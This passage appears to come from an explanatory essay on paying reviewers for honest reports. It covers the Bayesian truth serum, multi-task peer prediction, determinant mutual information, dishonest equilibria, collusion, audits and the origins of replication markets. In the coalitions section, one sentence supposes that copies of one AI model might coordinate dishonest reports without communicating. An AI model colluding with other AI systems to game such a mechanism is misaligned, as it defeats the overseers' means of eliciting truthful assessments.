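The best-known use of BTS on researchers is a 2012 survey in which Prelec and two colleagues asked American psychologists about questionable research practices. They emailed 5,964 psychologists and received 2,155 responses. Respondents reported whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices, how many other psychologists had, and how many of those would admit it. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay individuals. They instead told the BTS group that more truthful answers would lead to a larger donation to charity, and gave them a link to the *Science* article. For the control group, they promised a donation that did not depend on the answers. Some of the admission rates were:

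| Practice | Control group | BTS group |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early after finding the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Failing to report all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |

After correcting for testing ten practices, only the differences for stopping early and for unexpected findings remained statistically significant. The effect tended to be larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as we would expect if BTS reduced false denials. But this pattern depended partly on the few people who admitted falsifying data. Nobody knows the true rates, so we can't tell directly from the survey whether the higher figures are more accurate.

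Lehmann also objects that the design doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. Honesty is the best strategy under BTS only if the other participants are honest, yet the researchers asked respondents how many of their colleagues would lie. The theory also assumes that people's only private information about how common a practice is comes from their own conduct, but psychologists presumably learn a good deal about this from their colleagues.

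### Separating the payment from the promise

A few experiments come closer to testing the payment itself. Weaver and Prelec ran one version of their recognition test without explaining BTS to participants. Participants saw their scores during the test and claimed to recognize fewer made-up items as it progressed, which suggests that they learned which answers paid more. But Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, note that this test had only 27 participants.

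In experiments that Lehmann describes, Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people online to flip coins and roll dice, and paid them extra for reporting heads and high numbers. Telling people that BTS rewards honesty made them exaggerate less. Also showing another group their BTS scores after each report made little further difference, so most of the improvement seems to have come from telling people that honesty would be rewarded.

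Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to separate the possible causes more fully. In an earlier experiment, Schoenegger had found that BTS changed the answers to four of seven questions, on topics such as torture and free will. The two researchers repeated those questions with four groups and planned for 175 people in each:

- a BTS group, whose members predicted other people's answers and could win a bonus for honest ones;
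- a group with base pay and no bonus;
- a group in which a third of the members received a bonus of the same size without BTS;
- a group that made the predictions without a bonus.

They found no significant difference between the BTS group and the group with base pay alone. They had designed the study to detect a small effect (a Cramér's V of 0.1, on a scale where 0 means that two groups answer alike), so smaller effects remain possible. They also found weak evidence that making predictions by itself changes people's answers, so earlier comparisons between BTS and an ordinary survey may have picked up an effect of the extra questions. Even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that BTS made people more honest, because these questions have no known correct answers.

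The best evidence for an effect of payment comes from a related mechanism, the Bayesian market, which Baillon proposed in 2017. Answering "yes" means buying an asset worth the share of participants who answer "yes", and answering "no" means betting against it. The organiser sets the price. With a thousand reviewers and a price of 0.60, someone with a favourable impression expects the asset to be worth 0.70 and buys, while someone with an unfavourable one expects 0.45 and bets against it. The organiser doesn't need to know the exact prior, but the price has to fall between those two expectations.

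Lehmann reports that Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested a version of this market in 2022. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of marbles the experimenters had chosen. They could draw a marble from that box as a clue, but only after doing an extra task for no pay. The experimenters explained the payments in full and never told participants that honesty was the best strategy. People in the Bayesian market did more of the extra tasks than people on a flat fee, so the payment does appear to encourage effort, but they did fewer than people who were paid for a verified correct guess.

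Explaining how payments work doesn't always make people report honestly. *Belief Elicitation*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, tests the scoring method that pays in chances of winning a prize. The experimenters told participants the true probability, so participants could report honestly by repeating it. When they also received clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of people consistently told the truth. With peer prediction, an explanation can also show people how to coordinate on dishonest reports.

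A journal could withhold the formula and just tell its reviewers that honesty pays. But this is true only if the other reviewers are honest and the theory's assumptions hold, and Lehmann warns that people may stop believing such assurances if researchers overuse them. Someone who answers one survey has little chance to check whether honesty pays, but a reviewer paid for dozens of reports can compare the payments.

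## Multi-task peer prediction: paying for agreement beyond chance

If two reviewers report on only one paper, a journal can't tell careful agreement from a shared habit of approving everything. If they review several papers, the journal can detect the habit, because their reports on different papers match as often as their reports on the same paper. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, used this comparison to design a payment rule that requires neither a known prior nor forecasts of what other reviewers will say.

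### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

The simplest form of the payment uses two reviewers and three papers. The journal pays each reviewer 1 if their reports on a shared paper match, and subtracts 1 if the first reviewer's report on a second paper matches the other reviewer's report on a third. Those two reports concern different papers, so they match only as often as they would by chance, given how often each reviewer approves papers.

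In the running example, honest reviewers agree on the same paper with probability 0.64. Each likes 60% of papers, so their reports on different papers match with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Honesty therefore earns 0.64 − 0.52 = 0.12 on average. Two reviewers who always approve earn 1 − 1 = 0, and so does anyone who tosses a coin. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reviewing is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. (Reviewers who all report the opposite of what they think would earn the same.)

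If reading a paper takes 200 dollars' worth of time, the journal has to multiply these scores by at least 1,667 dollars. It can add the same amount to every payment so that nobody owes money. Honest reviewers then average 1,867 dollars a paper, and reviewers who approve everything get 1,667, even if they all do it. With peer prediction on a single paper, approving everything paid 3,200 dollars and honest reviewing paid 2,120.

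The reward shrinks when nearly all papers are alike. If a share s of papers is sound, honest reviewers with the same accuracy as before earn

2 × s(1 − s) × (0.8 − 0.3)²

on average. This is 0.12 when s is 0.6 but only 0.024 when s is 0.95, and the journal would then have to multiply scores by about 8,400 dollars to pay for the same reading.

The method handles only two verdicts, and it assumes that reviewers who make an effort are right at least half the time.

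### Longer scales

Most review forms offer more than two verdicts, and paying for exact matches then gives reviewers a reason to blur them. Suppose two honest reviewers reach these verdicts on the same paper with the following probabilities:

| | Reject | Major revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Major revision | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Accept | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

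The two reviewers agree on 60% of papers, and their recommendations on different papers would match 38% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.22. If both write "major revision" whenever they would have rejected a paper, they agree on 76% of papers and match across different papers 50% of the time. This raises their earnings to 0.26, but the journal no longer learns which papers they would have rejected.

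Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, found that this problem is common in a set of 325,523 peer assessments from a large online course platform. Exact matching is safe only if seeing one grader's grade makes every other grade less likely than usual from a second grader. That was true for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five, because when one grader gives 2 out of 5, another is unusually likely to give 3.

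Their remedy, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of verdicts i and j, compute

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same paper) − P(i) × P(j)

and treat the pair as a match if Δ is positive. In the table, "reject" and "major revision" occur together with probability 0.08, compared with 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 by chance, so they count as a match. Honest reviewers now earn 0.26 too. A strategy can only change which entries of Δ the reviewers collect, and honest reviewers already collect all the positive ones and none of the negative ones, so nobody can do better.

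Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness. It means that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and that reporting without looking at the work pays strictly less. Reviewers who do look at the work can still earn as much by misreporting in some cases. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two verdicts have the same pattern of positive and negative entries in Δ. Here "reject" and "major revision" have the same pattern, so reviewers earn just as much if they report them as one verdict.

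The journal also has to know which entries are positive, but not how large they are. It can estimate the signs from the reports if it has many papers, but with a limited number the guarantee becomes approximate.

### Paying for shared information

These payments all measure how much one reviewer's report reveals about another's. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) turned this into a general principle, which is to pay each reviewer the mutual information between the two sets of reports. Mutual information is zero when the two sets are independent and grows as one becomes a better guide to the other. Altering one set without access to the other, whether deliberately or at random, can't increase it. Lying, exaggerating and guessing all alter a reviewer's honest report in this way, so none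 of them can increase the reviewer's expected pay.

The best-known measure is Claude Shannon's, which compares the probability of each pair of reports with the probability it would have if the reports were independent:

mutual information = Σ P(i, j) × ln[P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

For the two reviewers it is 0.031. If one of them starts approving half of the papers they dislike, it drops to 0.012.

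But the journal doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate them from reports. The probability of any set of reports on k papers is a product of k entries from the joint table, so the average of any payment based on k papers is a polynomial of degree at most k in those entries. Shannon's formula contains logarithms, so no payment based on a fixed number of papers can equal it on average. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that the number of questions is large.

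Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, replaced Shannon's formula with the determinant of the joint table, which is a polynomial. With one reviewer's verdicts in the rows and the other's in the columns, the table is

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Unfavourable | 0.18 | 0.22 |

and its determinant is 0.42 × 0.22 − 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.06. If the first reviewer always approves, the top row becomes 0.60 and 0.40, the bottom row becomes zero, and so does the determinant.

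To see why garbling can't help, suppose a reviewer says "favourable" with probability u after a favourable impression and v after an unfavourable one. This multiplies the determinant by u − v, which lies between −1 and 1. If the reviewer approves every paper they like and half of those they dislike, u is 1 and v is 0.5, so the determinant halves to 0.03. The determinant keeps its size only if the reviewer always reports their true impression or always reports the opposite. This holds whatever the other reviewer does, provided that the other reviewer's reports carry some information.

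Kong calls such a mechanism dominantly truthful, meaning that honest reporting gives each reviewer the highest expected payment no matter what strategies the others use. Honest reporting also has a strictly higher expected payment than any strategy except relabelling the verdicts, if the reviewer expects at least one colleague with related impressions to be honest. Kong and Schoenebeck show that a mechanism with no prior knowledge can't pay less for relabelling than for honesty, because the journal can't tell whether reviewers have swapped "favourable" and "unfavourable".

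Determinant Mutual Information (DMI), as Kong named the measure, requires four shared papers when there are two verdicts:

1. The journal splits the four papers into two pairs.
2. Each pair scores 1 if both reviewers liked one paper and both disliked the other. It scores −1 if each reviewer liked exactly one paper but they chose different ones, and 0 otherwise.
3. The journal multiplies the two scores and pays each reviewer in proportion to the result.

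The average score for one pair is twice the determinant, or 0.12. The payment is the product of the scores from two separate pairs, so its average is proportional to the square of the determinant and here equals 0.0144. The square is positive even if the reviewers have opposite tastes, so the payment still rewards honesty in that case.

The reviewers don't need a common prior. The sceptic who thinks that only 30% of papers are sound, and who had reason to lie under the original peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, does best here by being honest. The payments can also help an editor identify good reviewers, because Kong proves that, with at least three informative reviewers whose errors are independent, average payments rank them by how closely their reports track the ground truth.

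### How many papers two reviewers must share

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that four shared papers are the minimum. With three or fewer, the only measure that garbling can never raise, and that a payment can match exactly on average, is one that always equals zero. The argument is short when there are two possible verdicts. The measure is a polynomial that must be zero when the reports are independent, which is exactly when the determinant is zero, so it must have the determinant as a factor. The measure must also never be negative, but the determinant can have either sign, so the factor has to appear twice. The squared determinant has degree four, which requires at least four shared papers.

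Dasgupta and Ghosh need only three papers because they assume that careful reviewers' impressions are positively related. Their average payment is twice the determinant itself, so it would be negative for honest reviewers with opposite tastes. Aznag and colleagues require honesty to be safe for every possible joint table. They prove that DMI is the only measure that meets this requirement, apart from changes of scale, for two verdicts and four or five papers. Other measures become possible with six papers.

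Reviewers have to share more papers when they use longer scales. Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that two reviewers who each choose among n verdicts need 2n shared papers, so a five-point scale needs ten. If one reviewer uses five points and the other only says yes or no, no fixed number is enough, because the expected payment to the reviewer with the longer scale must be zero. With three or more verdicts, DMI can also be zero even though the reviewers' impressions are related, in which case it gives them no reason to be honest.

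These minimum numbers make payments correct on average, but individual payments vary enormously. Kong's original payment depends on how the journal happens to pair the papers. Aznag and colleagues average over all the pairings, which gives the least variable payment possible for a fixed number of papers. For four papers, scaled so that the highest possible average is 1, the payments are:

| Reports on the four papers | Payment | Probability in the running example |
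|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer likes two, and they agree on all four or on none | 8/3 | 5.8% |
| Each reviewer likes two, and they agree on exactly two | −4/3 | 7.2% |
| Anything else | 0 | 87.1% |

The average payment is 0.058 and the standard deviation is 0.73, compared with 1.00 for Kong's version. For the average payment to cover $800 of reading, the journal would have to multiply these amounts by about $13,900. An honest reviewer would then usually receive nothing, occasionally receive $37,000, and slightly more often owe $18,500. Adding a constant would remove the debts but not the risk, and a cautious reviewer might decline the job or demand extra money. Even if the two reviewers had 40 papers in common, the standard deviation would be about 0.08, still larger than the average of 0.058.

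### What the theory assumes about the papers

DMI's guarantees depend on three conditions. The papers must be similar, meaning that every paper has the same joint table before anyone reads it, and independent, meaning that one paper gives no information about another. Each reviewer must use the same strategy for every paper. The reviewers must not communicate with each other.

Papers from different fields don't share a joint table, and this can make it more profitable not to read them. Suppose half of a journal's papers come from a field where 90% are sound and half from one where 30% are. Overall, 60% are sound, as before, and honest reviewers still earn 0.12 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. Suppose one reviewer instead approves everything from the first field and rejects everything from the second, without reading. An honest colleague likes 75% of papers in the first field and 45% in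 the second, so the two agree on 65% of papers. Their reports on different papers match 50% of the time. The reviewer who reads nothing therefore earns 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, more than an honest one.

If the journal compared reports only within a field, the expected pay from this strategy would fall to zero, but honest reviewers would earn only 0.075 on average. Finer categories would also leave fewer papers for any two reviewers to share. Reviewers can still coordinate on anything else that is easy to see, such as a paper's length.

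Reviewers who receive a batch of papers may not judge each one separately, and might, for instance, avoid rejecting the whole batch. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) shows that even for a reviewer who sees all the papers before reporting, honesty is still a best response to colleagues who use the same strategy for every paper. But if two reviewers both report "favourable, unfavourable, favourable, unfavourable" without reading the papers, Kong's original payment gives each 1, compared with 0.0144 for honesty in the running example. Giving each reviewer the papers in a random order is supposed to prevent this, but reviewers can recognise papers by their titles.

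Frongillo's result concerns what reviewers report after forming their impressions, but reading the papers takes time. A reviewer who has four papers and knows how they are paired can read one in each pair and give the other the opposite verdict. If the colleague is honest, this earns 0.0144 on average, the same as reading all four. Keeping the pairs secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reviewer can also earn the full amount by reading any three papers and choosing the last verdict so that two of the four are favourable. Larger groups help, since skipping one paper in a group of three lowers that group's average score from 0.36 to 0.31.

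Even a choice between two verdicts, "favourable" and "unfavourable", can cause trouble, because a reviewer's real opinion usually comes in degrees. Frongillo notes that DMI is generally not truthful in this situation, because it matters how far each opinion lies from the line dividing the two verdicts. Written comments need a further step, such as scoring by a language model, before these formulas can be applied to them.

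### When pay is not proportional to the score

Under all of these mechanisms, honesty maximizes a reviewer's average score. Honesty is therefore optimal if reviewers care only about average pay and the journal pays in proportion to the score. It can stop being optimal if the journal instead gives a bonus to everyone above a threshold or drops its lowest scorers.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show this for Correlated Agreement with two papers, each used once for the reward and once for the deduction. The lowest possible score is −1, which occurs when a reviewer approves only one paper and the colleague approves only the other. In the running example, an honest reviewer has a 6.5% chance of this score. A reviewer who approves both papers cannot get it, so one who only wants to avoid being dropped for a score of −1 should approve everything.

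They propose a stronger requirement, stochastically dominant truthfulness. When the others are honest, an honest reviewer must have at least as high a chance of reaching any given score as a reviewer using any other strategy:

P(honest score ≥ t) ≥ P(other score ≥ t), for every t

Honesty is then optimal for anyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones, however cautious they are and wherever the journal sets its threshold. None of the existing mechanisms they examined has this property without strong assumptions about how impressions are related.

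Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, as with cautious forecasters, also meets this requirement. But a single lottery makes the reward depend more on luck. Zhang and colleagues measure this with sensitivity, the amount the average score rises with effort divided by the score's standard deviation. If the journal pays for simple agreement on 100 papers, replacing the score with one lottery cuts sensitivity to a tenth. Dividing the papers into groups and holding a lottery for each recovers part of the loss.

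Their own mechanism, Enforced Agreement, avoids the lottery when there are two verdicts. The journal decides in advance how many favourable reports it will count, say six out of ten. If a reviewer submits eight, the journal changes two at random to "unfavourable", then pays for each match with the colleague. A reviewer who approves all ten has four changed at random and expects 5.2 matches, while an honest reviewer who likes exactly six expects 6.4. Lying can only replace likely matches with less likely ones, so it lowers the chance of reaching any given score. The proof requires the reviewers' impressions to be positively related, and it doesn't extend to three or more verdicts.

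Zhang and colleagues tested the mechanisms in simulations based on people's real judgements of whether chemical compounds were worth synthesising. Fifty simulated workers each judged 50 items, and the top-scoring quarter received a bonus. Enforced Agreement achieved a given level of effort for less money than any other mechanism tested, including those that paid in proportion to the score. The simulated workers responded to the incentives exactly as the theory assumes, so the experiment doesn't show whether human reviewers would do the same.

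## Dishonest equilibria and collusion

Under the original peer prediction method, two honest reviewers have an expected Brier score of 0.225, where lower is better. If both approve every paper, each approval implies a 0.70 forecast that the other reviewer will approve. The other always does, so the score improves to (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09. A reviewer who instead rejects a paper gets a forecast of 0.45 and a worse score of 0.3025, so always approving is an equilibrium. Always rejecting is another equilibrium, and its score of 0.2025 is also better than the honest score.

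*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) shows that different payments wouldn't solve this if the journal compares each yes-or-no report with only one other report. At least one of the two strategies, always reporting yes or always reporting no, would still pay more than honesty. For honesty to be an equilibrium, the highest payment has to go to reviewers whose reports match. Honest reviewers sometimes disagree and miss that payment, while two reviewers who always give the verdict that earns it collect it every time.

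Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, find between seven and nine equilibria when there are two verdicts. The running example has seven. In one of the subtler ones, reviewers approve every paper they like and 23% of those they dislike. This slight leniency gives them an expected score of 0.214, which is higher than the expected score from honest reporting.

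Waggoner and Chen's *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (2013) explains why nearly every mechanism of this kind has an uninformative equilibrium. If reviewers ignore the papers, they play an ordinary game in which each picks a verdict and earns a reward that depends on everyone's picks. Every such game with finitely many choices has an equilibrium, and the same strategies are also an equilibrium of the original mechanism. A journal can make these equilibria unrewarding, but it usually can't remove them all.

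### Agreeing on a paper's length

Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule gives no reward for blanket approval, but it still rewards reviewers who base matching reports on any feature that varies from paper to paper. Suppose half of all papers are long, and both reviewers approve the long ones and reject the short ones. They always match on the same paper and match half the time on different papers, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Honest reviewers score 0.12. If scores are multiplied by 1,667 dollars, reviewers who check only the length earn 833 dollars a paper, compared with 200 dollars for honest reviewers.

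If length is unrelated to quality, one honest reviewer among colleagues who report length earns zero on average, so nobody gains by deviating. Determinant Mutual Information has the same weakness, and pays an average of 0.25 when reviewers report length but 0.0144 when they report honestly. Its guarantee assumes that a reviewer has only one signal and can only report it or garble it, but length is a second signal that both reviewers see perfectly.

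*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that any mechanism that relies on reports alone, without information about how reviewers' signals are related, has some setting in which every reviewer prefers an equilibrium based on a low-effort signal, such as length, to the honest one. Of any two signals that the mechanism can elicit, one pays at least as well as the other. The reports don't show which signal is quality and which is length, so that one could be length. Reporting length would then pay at least as well as honesty and save the effort of reading.

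Reviewers would still have to settle on the same feature. In a later summary of this work, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), the three researchers concede that students grading one another's essays in a large class might not all choose the same one. They argue that the students could still arrive at similar grades by combining several superficial features, such as length, spelling and vocabulary.

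### What agreement can elicit

Even people who want to be helpful may hold back what they know if they are paid for agreeing with others. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) gives the example of someone who earns points for labelling a picture the same way as a stranger. Shown a woodcock, they may type "bird" in case the stranger doesn't know the species. The paper proves that paying for agreement can elicit common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, and that no mechanism without verification can guarantee more than this unless it makes assumptions about what people know.

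Reviewers can end up with even less than common knowledge. One of Waggoner and Chen's examples, recast here as peer review, has three kinds of paper:

| Paper | Share | What reviewer A sees | What reviewer B sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 40% | Flawed | Doubtful |
| Sound, but hard to judge | 35% | Sound | Doubtful |
| Plainly sound | 25% | Sound | Sound |

The journal asks whether each paper is more likely sound or flawed, and pays for matching answers. B thinks a doubtful paper is flawed with probability 0.40/0.75 = 0.53, so an honest B calls it flawed. When A sees a sound paper, B will call it flawed with probability 0.35/0.60 = 0.58, so A does better by calling it flawed too. B can then expect A to say "flawed" every time, so both end up calling every paper flawed, including the quarter that both know to be sound.

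The journal could instead ask both reviewers for the probability that a paper is sound, and pay them more the smaller the squared difference between their answers. The same back-and-forth reasoning would then lead both to answer 0.60, the overall share of sound papers, which the journal may already have known.

The standard for approval can drift in a similar way. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies people whose opinions come in degrees and who answer "yes" above some threshold. Suppose reviewers' impressions follow a bell curve, the correlation between any two reviewers is 0.5, and everyone starts by approving the best 70% of papers. A reviewer with a borderline paper expects a colleague to approve it with probability 0.62. If the journal pays for simple agreement, the reviewer does best to approve it, along with some slightly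 worse papers. As reviewers adjust to one another, the approval rate rises to 85%, then 98%. Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction prevents this rise but pushes the rate towards 50%, even if the journal wanted 70%.

A journal that knows how reviewers' signals are related can elicit more, but it still can't elicit every difference between signals. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, show that no mechanism can give people a strict incentive to reveal which of two signals they received if both lead to the same beliefs about everyone else's signals. Each possible report then has the same expected payment after either signal, so the best report after one is also the best after the other.

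Rewarding reviewers for agreement can penalize specialists who report errors that others cannot detect. Suppose a statistician likes a paper at first, then finds a fatal error that none of the other reviewers could detect. She still expects each colleague to approve the paper with probability 0.70, so if the reward depends only on agreement, she does better by approving it. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, if each report counts once towards the reward and once towards the deduction, approval earns her 0.10 on average and rejection loses her 0.10. The journal could compare her report with another statistician's, but it would need to find one who could detect the same error.

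### The Bayesian truth serum and the lone specialist

The Bayesian truth serum seems to avoid this problem because it rewards answers that are more common than predicted, even if few people give them. Suppose a thousand people review the paper. A hundred of them are statisticians who all see the error, answer "fatal error" and predict that 10% of reviewers will do the same. The other 900 predict 3%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 3.4%, so "fatal error" scores ln(0.10/0.034), or about 1.1. The statisticians do well because they expect one another to give the same answer.

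A lone statistician has no such expectation. If she can only approve or reject the paper, finding the error doesn't change what she expects the others to report, so she still expects 0.07 for approving it and −0.34 for rejecting it, like any reviewer with a favourable impression in the earlier example.

If a reviewer who finds a fatal error can report it, her score depends on how many such reports the others predict. If hers is the only one in a thousand reports, a share of 0.1%, she scores −2.3 when the typical prediction is 1% and +2.3 when it is 0.01%. But in the second case, a reviewer who invented an error would get the same score. Zhang and Chen point out that the theory behind the Bayesian truth serum assumes that everyone's signals have the same distribution once the truth is fixed. That assumption fails if one reviewer can see something the others can't.

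### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

If dishonest equilibria can't all be removed, the journal can try to make them pay less than honesty. Kong and colleagues do this for a single question with two verdicts. They choose a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on what reviewers observed. Then they fine a reviewer whenever all the *other* reviewers give the same verdict. Reviewers can't affect their own fines, so the equilibria stay the same, but if all reviewers always approve, they are all fined.

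The method works only if honest reviewers are rarely unanimous. With three reviewers and the Brier score, honesty pays better than always approving only if the fine exceeds 0.375. But a reviewer's two colleagues agree on 64% of papers when everyone is honest, so honest reviewers would often be fined. In another equilibrium, everyone says "favourable" at random 57.5% of the time. The two colleagues then agree on only 51% of papers, so with a fine this large, reviewers earn more than if everyone were honest.

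With ten reviewers, a reviewer's nine honest colleagues all agree on only about 10% of papers. One of Kong and colleagues' examples requires up to 30 reviewers, and they note that the task is impossible with two. The journal also has to know the prior.

Jurca and Faltings instead pay most for near-agreement, which requires at least four reviewers. In the running example, the journal could pay 1 for "favourable" if exactly two of a reviewer's three colleagues approve, and 1 for "unfavourable" if exactly one does. If the others are honest, a reviewer with a favourable impression expects 0.345 from honesty and 0.165 from lying. A reviewer with an unfavourable impression expects 0.338 from honesty and 0.248 from lying. Four reviewers who approve everything earn nothing. If the journal also makes a small payment to anyone who dissents from three unanimous colleagues, always approving is no longer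 an equilibrium.

Both methods require the journal to know the prior. The Disagreement Mechanism in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) avoids this by also asking reviewers to predict one another's reports. Each reviewer earns more by agreeing with colleagues, but total pay rises when people with different information give different answers. Among equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy, the honest one pays more than all others except those that only swap the labels. But this ranking assumes that reviewers have only one signal, so it doesn't rule out agreement on length.

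### What players did when payments were real

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested payments of Jurca and Faltings' type on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. In the game's story, a group of children visits one of two equally likely kinds of house on Halloween. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one kind and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and reports which kind it was to a clown, who pays according to everyone's reports.

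The same three or four players played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of earlier reports. Their bonus was their average payment per round. The researchers tried four payment rules:

| Payment rule | Earnings if all give the same report | Earnings if all are honest | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, "M&M's" pays most | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | About 46% with everyone reporting "M&M's" |
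| Matching pays, both reports pay equally | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% with everyone reporting "gummy bears" |
| Near-agreement pays most | $0.80 | $0.90 | No honest games, and under 5% with a fixed three-to-one split |
| Uniform reports pay very little | $0.15 | $0.50 | No honest games, and under 2% with uniform reports |

Under the first rule, only 8% of games began with everyone reporting "M&M's", so many groups learned to coordinate without talking. At most about 5% of games under either matching rule ended in honest play. The last two rules stopped most groups from settling on uniform reports, but didn't make players honest. Under the near-agreement rule, more than half of players used a strategy close to random guessing, perhaps because the rule was hard to understand. When people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, two-thirds were honest throughout.

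This is good evidence that people can find profitable dishonest equilibria, but weaker evidence that a journal should pay a flat fee. Players knew which sweet they had without any effort, whereas reviewers have to read the paper, and a flat fee gives them no reason to. Kong and colleagues also object that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real organiser would have every reason to do. Small groups that play together for 20 rounds can also coordinate unusually easily.

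### Coalitions and random matching

Near-agreement payments work less well if reviewers can plan in advance. Under the four-reviewer payments above, three reviewers could always approve and the fourth always reject. The three would earn 1 each and the fourth almost nothing, an average of about 0.75, compared with 0.34 for honest reporting. The group could make up for the fourth reviewer's loss by taking turns or sharing the money.

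Jurca and Faltings classify coalitions by whether everyone joins, whether members can follow different instructions, and whether they can pay one another. A public blog post is enough to organise members who all follow the same instruction, but giving them different instructions requires someone to know who they are. If everyone joins, follows individual instructions and shares the money, no payment rule can stop them, because they will choose whatever reports earn the most in total, true or not. One person with several accounts can do all this alone, and copies of one AI model might do it without any communication.

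Assigning reviewers at random makes private deals harder. Waggoner and Chen give the example of the ESP game, which randomly pairs players and rewards them for typing the same label for an image. Because players don't know their partners, the image is the main thing they can coordinate on. *Perceptions and Truth* (2013), on reputation systems, also suggests randomness as a defence against cliques, but without a formal analysis. Random assignment can't prevent reviewers from following a convention that everyone knows, such as approving long papers, and reviewers in a small field may know one another anyway. Random assignment also makes it less likely that a statistician's report will be compared with another statistician's.

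### Audits with and without peer prediction

An audit gives a reviewer something to match other than colleagues' reports. The journal asks a trusted expert to review a few randomly chosen papers and compares the reviewers' reports with the expert's. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare paying a flat fee for reviews of the remaining papers with paying by peer prediction. They prove that making honesty the best-paid equilibrium takes at least as many audits with peer prediction as with a flat fee, even though peer prediction provides an incentive without an audit. The proof covers all the existing mechanisms they examined that can be run without knowing the prior.

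Suppose that, in the running example, the expert is as accurate as an honest reviewer and the journal multiplies Dasgupta and Ghosh's scores by 5,000 dollars. If the journal audits a paper, the average payment beyond any fixed fee is 600 dollars for an honest report and zero for reporting the paper's length. Reading a paper costs the reviewer 200 dollars. If the journal pays a flat fee for unaudited papers, reading is therefore worthwhile when it audits at least a third of papers, whatever the other reviewers do. Larger rewards or penalties would reduce that share.

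With peer prediction on the unaudited papers, honest reviewers make 400 dollars a paper after the cost of reading, whether or not the journal audits it. Reviewers who agree to report a paper's length make 2,500 dollars if it is unaudited and nothing if it is audited. If the journal audits a share p of papers, they average 2,500 × (1 − p) dollars a paper. The journal would have to audit 84% of papers, instead of a third, to bring that average down to the 400 dollars that honest reviewers make.

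This result concerns only the number of audits needed to rule out a dishonest equilibrium that pays better than honesty, so it doesn't show that peer prediction always makes audits less effective. If reviewers would coordinate on honesty anyway, peer prediction can reward their effort without any audits. The proof also ignores the cost of the rewards, which is more reasonable when they are course grades than when they are payments from a journal.

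Peer prediction can also be combined with a small number of audits. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a 2015 proposal by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges student graders in layers. Teachers check the top layer, and peer prediction compares each lower layer with the one above it. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, so does each layer below it, and honesty is the only equilibrium. This works only if all the students know which layer they are in.

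## How replication markets work and how well they predict

If another team is going to test a claim, a journal can let people bet on the result. Reviewers can agree among themselves on what to report, but that doesn't change how an independent replication turns out.

The idea of rewarding researchers through bets goes back to Robin Hanson's essay *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), published in *Social Epistemology* in 1995. Hanson complained that academics earn rewards mainly for telling a good story, whether or not they are right. He proposed markets in "idea futures", in which a bank sells a pair of coupons for 10 dollars. One pays 10 dollars if a claim proves true, and the other pays 10 dollars if it proves false. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one coupon will pay. People then trade the coupons, and a price of 3.20 dollars for the first coupon implies a 32% chance that the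 claim is true.

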